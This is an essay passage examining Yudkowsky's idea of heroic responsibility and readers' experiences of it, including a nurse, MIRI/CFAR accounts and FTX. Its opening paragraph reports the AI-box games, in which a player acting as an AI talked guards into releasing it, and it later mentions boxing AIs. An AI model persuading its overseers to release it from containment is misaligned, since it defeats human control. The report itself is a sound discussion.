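Yudkowsky's first two opponents in the AI-box games were sure that nothing could persuade them to let the AI out, but both let it out. Their failure to imagine a convincing argument was therefore weak evidence that none existed. It is harder to learn anything else from the games because the transcripts are secret. One reader objected that secret data is anathema to science, and one opponent said there had been no cheap tricks but couldn't say more. We also can't infer much about how a trained guard would treat a real AI from three wins in five games against volunteers.

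#### Trying without expecting to succeed

Yudkowsky thought people should keep every reason for expecting failure in mind and still intend to win, without convincing themselves that they would. People find this tension hard to bear, and he thought they often escape it by giving up or accepting a bad solution. His examples of bad solutions included boxing the AI and building many untrustworthy AIs to keep one another in check.

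When people asked him how likely he was to build a Friendly AI, he said he didn't know how to answer. He even suggested that someone attempting the impossible might be justified in refusing to use probabilities. This is surprising from a writer whose early essays teach readers to treat every belief as a probability. It also doesn't free anyone from making an estimate. In simple terms, an attempt is worth making if

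p × V > C + q × H,

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success, C is the cost of trying, q is the chance of doing harm and H is the size of the harm. If success would be worth 10,000 times the cost and failure would hurt nobody else, any chance above 1 in 10,000 is enough. A person who makes the attempt has in effect judged that p is above that level, even if they refuse to name a figure. The last term matters too. A mathematician who spends ten years on a proof and fails loses ten years, but a reckless scheme to save the world may cost other people far more.

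### "There just aren't any excuses"

In chapter 75 of HPMOR, after bullies beat up a student called Hannah, Hermione says that the responsible thing is to tell Professor McGonagall and let her deal with it. Harry disagrees in the passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* entry, saying that with heroic responsibility, "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He says that telling a teacher doesn't make the teacher responsible, that neither following the rules nor trying one's best is an excuse, and that Hermione's job isn't finished until the other girls are permanently safe.

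The idea is partly an answer to bystander apathy, since a person who feels responsible for the outcome can't assume that somebody else will help. In a LessWrong discussion in November 2025, one user gave the example of E. D. Morel, who worked for a shipping company in the 1890s. He noticed that its ships took guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. Nobody had asked him to investigate, but he found out that people were being forced at gunpoint to give up the country's resources, and he campaigned to stop it. Another user mentioned Oskar Schindler, a factory owner who saved about 1,200 Jews in the Second World War.

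Both men were right about what was happening, which is why people admire them. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that a James Bond villain also pursues a huge goal that nobody gave him, despite society's disapproval. Heroic responsibility is about how hard a person pursues a goal, not whether the goal is good.

One reader objected that Harry, not Yudkowsky, recommends the idea. But Yudkowsky credited it with his own decision to try treating his wife's winter depression with lights. Before he put them up, he wrote that he would probably not have tried them, or sent her to Chile, without "that strange concept of responsibility".

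HPMOR also includes a warning about guilt. In *Chapter 91*, Professor Snape, who blames himself for the death of Harry's mother, talks to Harry after Hermione's death. Snape suggests that he himself may have been sent as an example of where such guilt leads.

Harry holds that a person should keep working until the problem is solved and that they are to blame if it isn't, but people can accept either idea without the other. The second is impossible to live up to if it applies to everything, because about 150,000 people die every day. A participant in the 2025 discussion asked whether heroic responsibility meant solving all the world's problems. Others answered that people choose which problems to take on, and have not failed in a duty if they leave the rest alone. That rule is more sensible than Harry's, but much milder.

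### In a hospital

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, an intensive care nurse in Ottawa who wrote on LessWrong, tried to apply heroic responsibility to her job. She predicted that if average people adopted it under average conditions, they would get in each other's way and 99% of them would quit within a year. She didn't plan to tell the other nurses on her unit about the idea, because she thought they would feel insulted or burn out.

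She described a patient with heart failure who was getting worse. Normally the staff would have put him on a ventilator by about the third day. But given his size and medical history, this would probably have meant six months in hospital, so the doctor had a good reason to wait. A nurse who felt personally responsible for the outcome might have fought the decision, and would have needed to be sure that she had weighed the risks at least as well as the doctor had.

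Her readers objected that if everyone is responsible for everything, it is hard to blame Alice for a mistake without also blaming Bob, Carol and Dan for not stopping her. A hospital also can't work if people argue over every decision until they all agree.

The danger grows with the number of people willing to act alone. Suppose that 20 staff members each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that they must override a treatment plan. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

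1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The calculation resembles the one for smoke in a waiting room. Having many people who might act helps when action is the right response, but when the right response is to leave things alone, a single person can spoil the outcome by acting.

Doctors have criticised their own profession's admiration for heroes. *Humanism Before Heroism* (Sarkar, 2021), an opinion article in a medical journal, argues that medicine should stop imagining brilliant individuals who save lives with no thought for themselves. It calls for a culture of teamwork that recognises clinicians' physical and emotional needs.

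A defender of heroic responsibility replied to Dixon-Luinenburg that it covers everything a person affects, not just one patient, so a nurse should keep quiet and let others make mistakes if interfering would make the hospital work worse. On this interpretation, heroic responsibility in a good hospital requires much the same behaviour as ordinary duty. The two differ when an institution is failing, so a nurse first has to judge whether hers is. Yudkowsky's later book on inadequate institutions was about this same judgment, which he had trouble getting right in the case of the Bank of Japan.

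Another reader pointed out that an invention has to succeed only once, so a person can make an all-out effort on it and then rest. A nurse who makes that effort for each patient will never get to stop, because patients keep arriving.

### What readers say it did to them

One reader of "On Doing the Impossible" wrote that Yudkowsky had "totally changed my direction". The reader had tended to give up on moderately hard problems and now planned to revisit many things he had thought he couldn't do. He wrote this on the day he read the essay, so he didn't yet know whether the plan would work. Another reader, who also found the essay helpful, thought such reasoning would persuade only people who already admired Yudkowsky.

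Dixon-Luinenburg reported a more lasting effect. She wrote that heroic responsibility had become part of her values, whether she liked it or not, and that she would probably leave nursing. One reader was sad to hear this because Dixon-Luinenburg seemed to enjoy the work and had shown LessWrong users that it was worthwhile.

In *The Importance of Sidekicks*, Dixon-Luinenburg wrote that she had never been ambitious, and that it bothered her that people in the rationalist community kept trying to change that. At a CFAR test session in 2014, Anna Salamon talked about having an "aura of destiny". Dixon-Luinenburg understood this as picturing oneself 25 years later, after saving the world, and she couldn't do it. A friend suggested that she might be like Samwise in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose loyalty allows Frodo to succeed. She had considered leaving the community because it focused on heroes,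 and suspected that others like her had left, but she found someone to work with and stayed.

The first reply, which a LessWrong user later attributed to Yudkowsky, apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes. He wanted to reassure people who weren't heroes but didn't know how. Other readers disliked the role of sidekick almost as much as that of hero. One worried that "heroes" would exploit "sidekicks", and another thought it healthier to work as someone's assistant and stop thinking about the job at six o'clock.

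Heroic responsibility can also trap people in harmful personal relationships. One LessWrong user called the idea "immensely toxic" in his friendship with someone who threatened suicide and blamed him for not helping enough. He got out by deciding that he had done plenty and that his friend was responsible for her own life. When someone objected that nobody can impose heroic responsibility on another person, he answered that Harry's words contain no such exception. He wasn't certain that he would have left sooner if he had never heard of the idea.

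#### MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that she had said little publicly about that time, largely because she was afraid. She found it easier to speak after Zoe Curzi described her experience at Leverage, another organisation with links to the rationalist community.

The replies disagreed about what had gone wrong. Someone writing as Taylor's former employer thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Another commenter thought scrupulosity, an excessive fear of doing wrong, was common to several breakdowns among people concerned about AI, and wanted MIRI and CFAR to change the incentives they gave people, not just add the topic to a course. Another pointed to an informal circle that had allegedly included Taylor. The circle regarded ordinary society as corrupt and encouraged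 people to free themselves from it, sometimes with psychedelic drugs. A person mentioned in that comment later corrected a false claim in it.

The dispute was partly about whether people were becoming isolated. One participant said they had come to feel that friends and family outside the group couldn't understand the world's problems, because they lacked the group's reasoning tools and leaders. Another replied that this matched their own experience "zero percent".

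Someone who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR was very confident that Leverage had done more widespread harm, and of a different kind. But that person could vouch only for the period since mid-2017, after most of Taylor's time at MIRI. Someone can also have had a bad experience in an office where a colleague had a good one.

These accounts make it easy to see how the harm could happen. A person already prone to guilt learns that the world is in danger and that trying one's best is no excuse, and may then find it hard to rest. But the accounts don't show how often this happens. If 20 people were seriously harmed, that would be one in ten of 200 readers, but one in a thousand of 20,000. Praise is no easier to count. A grateful reader can leave a comment in a minute, while someone who was harmed may stay silent for years, as Taylor did.

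Nobody appears to have published a survey comparing the wellbeing of AI safety workers who do and don't accept heroic responsibility. Such a survey could help, but its results would need careful interpretation, since people who feel guilty easily may be more attracted to the idea in the first place.

#### Harm to other people

Critics also worry about what ambitious people do to others. In a discussion on the EA Forum, someone wrote that the people behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, had done enormous damage but also had an ambition and urgency that the effective altruist community sorely lacks. Another participant, who often felt heroic responsibility personally, didn't want to encourage it in others because they thought it led people to take on more than they could handle and had a bad record even without counting FTX. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried,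 of fraud in 2023, but it didn't decide why he committed it, so the conviction is no evidence that heroic responsibility played a part.

### Setting limits

Yudkowsky had proposed a limit long before he wrote Harry's speech. In "Ethical Injunctions", another essay from October 2008, he argued that people should keep to certain prohibitions even when they think they have found a good reason to break one, because the reason is more likely to be mistaken than the prohibition. That month, he also said he was "aghast" at how many readers of the AI-box story assumed he had no ethics.

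This is compatible with what Harry says. He denies that Hermione has done her duty just by following the rules, but he doesn't say that she may do anything she likes to the bullies. In the 2025 discussion, one LessWrong user insisted that heroic responsibility requires getting the job done without breaking moral rules. But phrases such as "whatever it takes" are easy to read as permission to break them, and many people who enjoyed the novel will not have read the essay.

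Rationalists have also tried to correct the impression that a hero works alone. *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for the community's winter Secular Solstice gatherings, credits the people who do the office work behind a great project. The speaker still believes that sometimes somebody has to act and no one else will, but asks listeners how they know this is true before they take responsibility for the world. They could often find out by asking. The Singularity Institute, for example, had neglected to ask most of its own advisers until Muehlhauser phoned them.
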